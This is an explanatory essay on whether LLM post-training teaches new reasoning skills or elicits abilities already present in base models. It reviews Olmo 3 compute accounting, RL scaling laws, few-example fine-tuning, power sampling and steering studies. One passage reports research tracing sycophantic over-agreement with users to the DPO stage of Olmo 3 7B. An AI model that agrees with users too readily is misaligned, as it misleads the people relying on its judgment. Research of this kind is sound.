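The AIME row is the best evidence here for the teaching position. The first 750 steps added 1.8 points and the next 1,550 added 5.6, so the model was still improving well after a change of style should have been complete. The team stopped training because it ran out of compute, and notes that performance had not fully levelled off. But this is one training run, and the smaller 7B model was less consistent. During its RLVR stage, it gained 1.9 points on AIME 2025 and lost 3.0 on AIME 2024.

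The largest gains came on tests that resemble the training prompts. IFBench rose by 33.7 points during RLVR, and nearly 30% of the prompts were instruction-following tasks whose constraints came from IFEval and from IFBench's own training set. Another 15,000 prompts came from OMEGA's training set. This is legitimate because the test problems are different, but the overlap suggests that the model gained skill at particular kinds of task more than it improved at reasoning in general. Factual recall and chat both got worse between the end of DPO and the end of RLVR.

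The developers' wording fits both views. They wanted a base model whose later capabilities could be "easily elicited during post-training", but they also call SFT an efficient way of "acquiring strong reasoning capabilities".

### How much of the compute is reinforcement learning?

RLVR used about 9% as much computing time as pre-training, or about 8% of the total for the Think model, based on the GPU-hours in the first table. The wall-clock account from Ettinger and colleagues implies a somewhat higher figure of about 140,000 GPU-hours (26 days on 224 chips), though that includes lost time. Both estimates put the ratio well above the 3.75% reported for R1-Zero.

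The figure depends on what one counts. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating the model's attempts. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips that update the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts to arrive. RLVR used about 7% as much energy as pre-training. If one counts all the experiments and failed runs behind the whole Olmo 3 family, reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours rises to 17%. By that measure, mid-training and the search for good data mixtures took about 30%, far more than their small share of the final runs. These figures exclude the 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different kind of chip, that the team used to generate synthetic training data.

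Some developers have since scaled reinforcement learning much further. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. At $2 per GPU-hour, all of Olmo 3 Think 32B's training before the extended run would have cost about $2.75 million. Each step of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning covered roughly 25,000 attempts and about 3 billion tokens, so six or seven steps processed as many tokens as Olmo's whole RLVR stage.

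As the spending accumulated, the Pro model's score on the software-engineering benchmark DeepSWE rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. This shows that a developer could spend millions of dollars on reinforcement learning and still see gains, though the dollar cost doesn't give its share of the models' total compute.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Rising scores in one run after another don't tell us where the rise will end. Khatri and colleagues tried to predict that, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of it concerned an 8-billion-parameter model practising on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of these problems at random, and every 100 training steps they gave the model 16 attempts at each. The average pass rate on these held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

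$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

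The law is easier to read in terms of odds. Let $s$ be the share of the possible gain that the model has achieved, $(R_C - R_0)/(A - R_0)$. Then $s = 1/(1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B)$, and dividing $s$ by $1-s$ gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Each doubling of compute therefore multiplies the odds by $2^B$. In the team's comparisons, $B$ was about 2 for their best recipe, so a doubling roughly quadruples the odds. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.20 (an invented number) and has a ceiling of 0.61, the value they fitted for that recipe. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ it has made half the possible gain and scores about 0.41. Twice that compute brings it to 80% of the gain and a score of 0.53. Four times the compute raises the score to 0.59, and eight times raises it to 0.60. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds less than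 two points.

In the main test, a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements stayed close to the prediction. The researchers did the same for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, fitting up to 16,000 hours and predicting up to 45,000. In the smaller experiments they fitted 8,000 hours and predicted 16,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

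This result is useful for planning a training run, but most of these forecasts cover a single doubling of compute, and Scout's covers a little under a tripling. They give little evidence of what would happen with ten or a hundred times more. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, where the curve is less regular.

More importantly, the law holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Adding compute means making more passes over the same problems, and the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training ones. Khatri and colleagues saw AIME 2024 scores rise along with the held-out pass rate in their largest runs. With small batches, though, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out pass rate kept improving. So a run can continue to follow the law after it has stopped improving on other kinds of problems.

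Reweighting answers that the base model could already give can produce a curve of the same shape, so the shape isn't evidence for teaching over elicitation either. The derivation is in a later section.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling $A$ is more relevant to this dispute, and Khatri and colleagues found that it changes. If it were a fixed property of the base model, that would be strong evidence for elicitation, because no improvement in training could raise performance past it.

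The clearest case is the numerical precision of the model's last layer. One program writes the model's attempts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise numbers in that layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The loss function, which determines how much each token of an attempt counts in an update, also mattered a great deal. The baseline method ignores some tokens once their probability has shifted too far since the model wrote them. CISPO keeps those tokens but limits their weight, and it reached a much higher performance ceiling. Larger batches also helped. Increasing response length from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised final performance. Changing the number of attempts per problem made almost no difference when the total batch size stayed the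 same.

These effects are not additive. When the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and then undid one choice at a time, most versions ended near the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even the change in numerical precision barely mattered for the 8B model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. Several of the choices seem to fix overlapping problems, so any one of them appears to matter a lot when the others are missing.

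A ceiling that moves by nine points because of rounding measures what a particular training recipe achieves in practice, not the base model's knowledge. This weakens one argument for elicitation, since a run that levels off may have reached the limits of its training method rather than the base model's. It doesn't help the case for teaching much, though, because more precise arithmetic doesn't give the model any new mathematics to learn. A model that improves when its updates are less noisy might be gaining new skills or becoming more reliable at old ones.

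The base model still makes a large difference. Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and many more in total, surpassed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was far higher.

### What a given amount of pre-training can reach

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected public leaderboard scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They call this score the capability boundary, and use it to represent what good post-training can achieve with that much pre-training.

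They then checked whether the boundary moves over time. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. The boundary stayed nearly the same on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and BBH and MuSR, two collections of reasoning tasks. On these, the share of newer models under the old boundary was within two percentage points of what the researchers intended. Post-training methods changed a lot over those months, yet the best scores on these benchmarks for a given amount of pre-training hardly changed.

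In mathematics, by contrast, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary on MATH Lvl 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Additional models released up to March 2026 showed the same pattern, with most of the advance among models with a lot of pre-training compute. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Lvl 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, but only from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro.

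Olmo 3 fits this pattern. Its 32B base model took about $10^{24}$ operations to pre-train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. For that much compute, the boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted across all the leaderboard periods gives an attainable score of 54% on MATH Lvl 5. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2% on MATH as a whole. Even if all its mistakes were on level-5 problems, which make up about a quarter of the test, it would score about 85% on them. Its long answers account for some of the difference.

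The contrast between subjects supports part of each position. Base models already come close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, as the SAH would predict for knowledge. They fall well short of it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, so post-training has more room to improve scores there. If the boundary in mathematics keeps rising while pre-training compute stays the same, that might suggest that better post-training has been adding the skill.

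But base models with the same amount of pre-training compute can still differ. One from 2025 may have seen far more worked mathematics than one from 2023, and Olmo's mid-training shows how much difference that can make. In distillation, a student that learns from a stronger teacher's solutions also benefits from the compute that went into the teacher, and that compute is left out of an analysis that counts only the student's pre-training. Zhang and colleagues say they don't treat compute as the only driver.

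Contamination seems a less likely explanation, at least for the strongest models. If it were inflating scores, models released after the AIME 2025 contest should do better on it than their scores on a MATH subset would predict. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$), which leaves room for a modest effect.

### Giving each stage its share of the credit

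We can attribute an improvement to post-training only by comparing models that share a base model. Olmo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, compared earlier with scores of 0.9 and 78.1 on AIME 2025, have different base models. The results after each training stage still explain part of the gap. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 66.2 before DPO and RLVR, so those two stages together added 11.9 points on the same base model. Most of the remaining gap can only be attributed to pre-training, mid-training and SFT jointly.

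The Olmo team used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as SFT training examples, and DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Some of what the Olmo model gained from SFT therefore came from another developer's reinforcement learning. A developer who compared only the stages of its own pipeline would give reinforcement learning too little credit.

Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. The 32B model gained 7.4 points on AIME 2025 during RLVR, but the same training could add more or less in a pipeline with different earlier stages.

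The xAI and OpenAI comparisons can't support even this much, because they compare products with a tenfold difference in reinforcement learning compute and hold nothing else fixed. The ScaleRL experiments on the 8B model do hold other factors fixed, as does Xiaomi's comparison of DeepSWE scores within a single run.

Public intermediate models let researchers trace a behaviour to a training stage and to a kind of data within it, which they could not do by comparing finished models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for the 7B Olmo 3 model's tendency to agree with users too readily. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through RLVR. When the researchers repeated DPO from the SFT model with different parts of the preference data, pairs made by contrasting a strong and a weak model produced more of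 the behaviour than pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model offers another clean comparison, because no SFT or DPO comes in between. But Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the base model has already seen the test problems, training with meaningless rewards can work as well as training with correct ones, and the improvement is then not evidence that the model learned to solve problems. They released Olmo 3 RL-Zero partly for this reason, after removing overlaps between its reinforcement learning problems and the pre-training and mid-training data.

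Holding the base model fixed shows which stage raised the score, but not whether that stage taught a new skill or made an existing one reliable. Khatri and colleagues say that an earlier project, ProRL, found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Supporting that claim requires repeated attempts by the base model as well as a higher pass@1.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on small models that tested how best to divide a given compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, so extra reinforcement learning helped more once pre-training had given the model a good start. Pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Pass@16 results were more mixed, and in some cases using the same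 compute for further pre-training improved them more.

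## The case for elicitation: small amounts of post-training produce most of the gain

If a base model already has most of an ability, a small amount of well-aimed post-training should be enough to bring it out. Researchers have found large gains in mathematics from training on about a thousand worked solutions, and even from practice on a single problem. Some methods produce much of the gain without any post-training.

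### Lambert's account of post-training

Nathan Lambert set out this view in a 2025 essay, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. In his account, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season. A team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year on aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during the season than they do from one chassis to the next. His own example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose second version raised an average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of pre-training alone. (Lambert counts mid-training as post-training, so some of those 13 points may belong to what others would call the base model.)

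His main argument compares two ways of improving a model at mathematics. Toshniwal and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 14 million worked solutions, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a few thousand problems now reaches much higher scores. This would be odd if the model didn't already know the mathematics, because RLVR can only reinforce methods that appear in the model's own attempts.

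But the number of problems is a poor measure of the amount of training, because reinforcement learning samples many attempts at each one. Lambert also doesn't compare two runs with the same base model, and later base models had usually seen more mathematics.

Lambert nonetheless calls the SAH wrong. He agrees with LIMA that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but thinks the paper left casual readers with the wrong lesson, that post-training is only about style. He sees nothing superficial about long written-out reasoning, because it is a way of answering that also affects which problems the model gets right. He also thinks scaling up data matters for performance and accepts that post-training can teach new skills.

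His claim is mainly that eliciting a behaviour takes far less training than teaching one. Since it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new, he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pre-training. Someone who doesn't share that assumption can fairly ask for evidence from the base model.

### Prompting a base model

An early version of the argument relied on prompting instead of training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, known as URIAL, in which a carefully designed prompt made a base model follow instructions. The prompt didn't change the model's parameters, so the model must have gained this ability in pre-training.

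Prompts also affect base models' scores in mathematics. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a recent base model, reports that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH500. On harder problems, the examples could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out and sampled many attempts instead. Two other recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, could solve difficult tasks this way, though infrequently. The elicitation view predicts this pattern, in which the ability is present but unreliable.

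The best reply is that mid-training may already have taught these models the skill. The AliceAI developers mention a "reasoning stage" in their model's training, which seems similar to Olmo 3's mid-training with reasoning data. URIAL's result concerns instruction following, which is close to the format that even critics of the SAH expect a model to learn quickly.

### About a thousand worked solutions

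In early 2025, two teams repeated LIMA's experiment with competition mathematics. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that had already been through its developer's post-training.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then drew 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also tried "budget forcing", which adds the word "Wait" to the model's text when it is about to stop reasoning, so that it continues.

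In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed a pool of tens of millions of problems to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They chose solutions that explained the crucial steps at length and checked intermediate results. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on two much larger public datasets.

| Source | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
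| Muennighoff and colleagues | none | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| | 1,000, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | none | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| | 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| | 100,000 (NuminaMath) | 6.5 | 59.2 |

The two teams measured different starting scores for the same model, so it is safer to compare rows within a team. Both found a gain of more than 20 points on AIME from 1,000 examples or fewer. Muennighoff and colleagues got no substantial further gain from training on all 59,000 examples. Only 53.6% of their 1,000 training solutions were correct, which agrees with the earlier results on spoiled training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights.

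Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples a model needs depends on how completely pre-training covered the subject and how well the examples show how to use that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task itself. To test the role of pre-training, they fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one but was pre-trained on worse mathematics and code data. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model.

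This is good evidence that the 817 examples didn't supply most of the mathematics. It also supports the view that post-training teaches new skills, because it shows how much the result depends on earlier training. The two starting models differ in their post-training as well, so we can't attribute the 47 points to pre-training alone. An instruct model's post-training may already have included many worked solutions, in which case the 817 examples were only the last part of a long period of post-training.

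The comparison with 114,000 examples is also weaker evidence against the teaching view than it seems, because it used the early OpenThoughts release, and Guha and colleagues later got better results with 12,000 better-made examples.

More data from a strong teacher still helped. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 72.6% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on about 800,000 examples. From the same starting score of 26.7%, training on 1,000 examples added 23.3 points, about half of the 45.9 points added by the larger set. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match the larger set.

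### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the training set much further, to one problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, copying the problem until it filled each batch. With the best single problem, RLVR raised the model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost identical results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

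Another problem that worked well is to find the speed of the wind from the pressure on a sail. The base model could usually do everything up to the last step, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, but the answer key had 12.8, so the only thing RLVR could teach directly was a slightly wrong value. In 128 attempts, the base model answered 12.7 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time, so RLVR had some answers that matched the key to reinforce from the start.

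The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its benchmark average then rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model trained on a geometry problem instead, its average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after it had mastered the problem. Scores improved in every area of MATH500, whichever area the training problem came from. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A mathematics problem can't have taught the model chemistry, so it must have improved how the model used the chemistry it already knew.

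Wang and colleagues, however, attribute much of this gain to fixing the format of the answers, both with one problem and with the full set, though they say the sail problem brought some gain beyond that. On one test problem, before this training, the model repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer. Even training on problems for which the model almost never earned a reward raised its MATH500 score, by 9 points in one case and 18 in another. So the one-problem result partly reflects a misleadingly low initial score.

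The effect was also much weaker in other models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and the full set raised it only to 19.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem, 47.9% with sixteen and 49.1% with all 1,209. That model could already lay out a long solution, and it gained more from the additional problems.

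Training on one problem still took a lot of computation. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so 2,000 steps come to about two million attempts at that problem. The experiment is strong evidence that RLVR needs little new information from its problems, but it doesn't show that RLVR needs little computation.

### Better sampling from an untrained base model

Suppose reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers it already considered likely. It should then be possible to get the same effect by changing how we sample from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this directly. If the base model gives a complete solution $\mathbf{x}$ the probability $p(\mathbf{x})$, they sample it with probability proportional to

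$$p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This "power distribution" makes likely solutions even likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

Developers already do something similar by lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power. The two methods can give opposite results, because low-temperature sampling picks each token without taking into account what could follow it. Suppose a model starts Natalia's problem by halving 48 with probability 0.4, and then always reaches the right answer, 72. With probability 0.6 it starts by doubling 48, and then gives 144 or 96 equally often. (These probabilities are invented.) The right solution is the most likely complete solution, with probability 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each wrong one.

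With $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling weights the first steps by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model chooses to halve only 16% of the time. The power distribution weights complete solutions, with $0.4^4$ for the one that reaches 72 and $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$ for the other two, so the model gets 72 about 61% of the time.

No one can add up the probabilities of all possible solutions, so Karan and Du use a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The base model writes a block of text, picks a random point in what it has written so far, and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm replaces the old version $\mathbf{x}$ with the new version $\mathbf{x}'$ with probability

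$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\mathbf{x}')^{\alpha}\, q(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{x}')}{p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}\, q(\mathbf{x}' \mid \mathbf{x})}\right\}$$

where $q(\mathbf{x}' \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. At no point does the procedure check an answer or update a parameter. It does generate nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

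The GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained only on mathematics, whereas HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 25.2 of the 28.9 points that GRPO adds. Perhaps more strikingly, just lowering the base model's sampling temperature recovers 19.4 points, or about two thirds of GRPO's apparent benefit.

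The best counterargument comes from harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same sampler on three newer base models, with a moderately low temperature as the baseline. On MATH500, the sampler recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, where they tested two of the models, it gave no consistent gain over ordinary methods. When they allowed longer answers, the sampler also produced more responses that ended in repetition or had no final answer.

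A sampler that favours likely solutions can help only when those solutions tend to be right. One of these base models solved about 10% of AIME problems per attempt, so its most likely solutions were mostly wrong. Reinforcement learning uses a checker, so it can raise the probability of a correct solution to which the base model assigns a low probability. This rules out the idea that reinforcement learning merely makes likely solutions more likely. It is still compatible with the elicitation view, because the base model may already have been able to produce the correct solution.

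### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for reasoning behaviours inside base models. They hypothesised that a base model can already check a result, go back a step or set a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, using a small neural network trained on the model's internal activations. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards writing that kind of sentence when added to its activations. Finally, they had the base model write every token of new solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the reasoning model's activations to pick a category and added the matching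 vector to the base model's activations.

This hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests, across four pairs in which the reasoning model came from reinforcement learning alone. Steering at only about 12% of tokens raised the largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. With random vectors in place of the learned ones, the hybrid did worse than the unaided base model.

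For distilled models, the hybrid recovered only about 11% of the gap, a figure that includes QwQ-32B, which was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may reflect a weakness in how they found the vectors. Their conclusion makes it hard to cite this study alongside LIMO and s1 as evidence for elicitation, because both depend on solutions from stronger models. Perhaps a thousand such solutions elicit existing skills while 800,000 teach new ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

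For reinforcement learning, the main counterargument is that the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which chooses when and how to intervene. The researchers also fitted the vectors to predict that model's next tokens. So few vectors could hardly store answers, but a base model that needs a trained model to guide it can't reason well alone. The recovery also fell on harder tasks. On MATH500, it was 95% for the smallest model but only 50% and 60% for the two largest, where reinforcement learning had added more. Knowing when to check a result is also a skill, so "learning when" could count as learning a new skill.

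### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a solution's tokens account for the gain from post-training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without any SFT, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain.

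Making the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model almost always did, was enough to raise its pass@1 to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The word probably leads the model to produce the kind of text in which people work through problems carefully, since it seems unlikely to teach the model any mathematics.

Some of the later substitutions look like good judgement. In one solution, the base model had just added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model's next token was "Wait", and a check for double counting followed. But simple rules that inserted "Wait" or a similar word at fixed kinds of position sharply lowered the base model's pass@1, to 4.5% or less. In the successful solutions the team examined, about three quarters of the substitutions only changed ordinary wording. The benefit must come from making the right choice at the right point,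 and no one has found a rule for doing that.

These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so even 4% is roughly 250 tokens taken from the trained model in each one, and each of them affects all the text that follows. When the researchers kept the opening word but used the base model's most probable token at the later positions, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, so the trained model was choosing tokens there that the base model would not have ranked first. Given 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's choices were useful beyond what its own coverage shows. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

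### Why the scaling curves keep rising

Proponents of elicitation argue that post-training can take a long time even when the base model already has the ability, because rare behaviours take longer to make reliable. GRPO needs at least one success in a group of attempts to learn from a problem. With 16 attempts per group, a model that succeeds 30% of the time gets at least one success in 99.7% of groups. At a success rate of 1%, that falls to 15% of groups, and at 0.1% to 1.6%. The model therefore improves much sooner on problems it often solves than on those it almost never solves.

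Reweighting can even produce the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning runs. The distribution that maximises the RLVR objective, with its penalty for drifting from the reference model, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each correct attempt gains the same factor, $K = e^{1/\beta}$, over each wrong one, and an attempt with zero probability stays at zero. If the model starts with success rate $p_0$, its odds of success grow from $p_0/(1-p_0)$ to $K$ times that. Now assume, for simplicity, that longer training acts like a larger $K$, which grows with compute $C$ as $(C/C_1)^B$ from some starting amount $C_1$. Then

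$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{C}{C_1}\right)^{B} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^{B}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{mid}} = C_1\left(\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)^{1/B}$$

This is the S-shaped law from the scaling experiments. Problems that the base model always solves set the starting score $R_0$, and problems it never solves keep the ceiling $A$ below 100%. With $B = 2$, a problem with a starting success rate of 1% reaches the halfway point at about 10 times $C_1$, and one that starts at 0.01% reaches it at about 100 times $C_1$. A benchmark that mixes such problems would keep improving over a very wide range of compute, even though the model never produced a solution that the base model could not have produced.

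The assumption about $K$ is made only for convenience, and a model that was learning new methods could follow the same curve. The explanation is also a little too flexible, because it can describe almost any late improvement as a rare behaviour that took a long time to become reliable. It therefore depends on the practical limit in the definition of elicitation. If a base model would solve a problem only once in a billion attempts, training that makes it solve the problem reliably has taught it something.

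## The view that it depends on what the base model can already reach

Li and Liu call the behaviours that a base model can practically produce its accessible support. By their definition, training elicits behaviours when it makes those already in this set more frequent, and teaches new ones when it enlarges the set. Whether a behaviour is practical to produce depends on the budget for sampling and search, and on how far training may move the model away from the base model. They think it is a mistake to ask whether SFT or reinforcement learning teaches new skills, because those names describe only training objectives.

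On this view, the same loss function can reinforce solutions a model can already reach or teach it new ones. When Toshniwal and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on its own correct solutions, SFT reinforced solutions the student had already shown it could reach. When they used the 405B teacher's solutions, SFT could in principle have taught the student something new. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on ordinary examples. Reinforcement learning uses a checker to pick out rare successes, so a fair comparison would fine-tune on solutions that a checker had also selected.

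### Four kinds of behaviour

Li and Liu describe four regimes, according to how hard it is for the base model to reach a behaviour.

Some behaviours are already common in the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a LiveCodeBench problem that asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. In eight of 16 attempts, their base model kept the numbers in a sorted list and used binary search to find the closest ones. After reinforcement learning, it did so in all 16. Training only had to make the model use a method consistently that it already used half the time, and SFT on suitable examples could probably have done the same.

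Other behaviours are rare but turn up after enough attempts. On an AIME 2024 problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, the same base model gave the right answer 3 times in 1,024. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake making rare successes common for teaching a new skill, because it can make a benchmark score jump. A rare success may also be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would be right about once in 1,024 attempts, and three right answers are weak evidence that the model could solve the problem.

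A behaviour may also require a series of unlikely steps that must all succeed, which Li and Liu call a barrier. As an invented example, suppose a program has four parts and the model writes each part correctly once in 100 attempts. A complete program then works once in 100 million attempts, and ordinary sampling will almost never find one. If tests can check each part separately, and the developer keeps every part that passes, about 400 attempts are enough. Li and Liu count training on solutions found this way as teaching, because the developer has changed how the model generates its attempts.

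Finally, some behaviours have no support at all, usually because the base model lacks the information they need. Suppose a program must call a function in a company's private library, and the function's name is ten random letters. A guess would be right once in 141 trillion attempts on average. Reinforcement learning would have no success to reward, and SFT on examples without the function wouldn't teach the model its name. Training on a few examples that use the function would solve the problem, as would putting the library's manual in the prompt. Li and Liu stress that "unsupported" describes the current model, budget and training process, so a behaviour that is unsupported now may not stay that way.

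### How far reweighting can go

For common and rare behaviours, the reweighting formula from the elicitation account of scaling curves gives the effect of reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model. It takes only a few lines to derive. Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to some problem, $R(y)$ the reward, and $q(y)$ the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

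$$\sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where the probabilities $q(y)$ must add up to 1. To impose that condition, subtract $\lambda\left(\sum_y q(y) - 1\right)$ from the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $q(y)$ gives $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ times $e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}$. The second factor is the same for every response, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

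$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $1/\beta = 5$. A behaviour with a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99, which become 148 to 99, or a probability of about 60%. A one-in-a-million behaviour rises only to about 0.015%. Raising it to 50% would take a $1/\beta$ of about 13.8, compared with 4.6 for the 1% behaviour. As a developer relaxes the penalty, each behaviour becomes common at its own threshold. Li and Liu think this can explain why a behaviour sometimes seems to appear suddenly.

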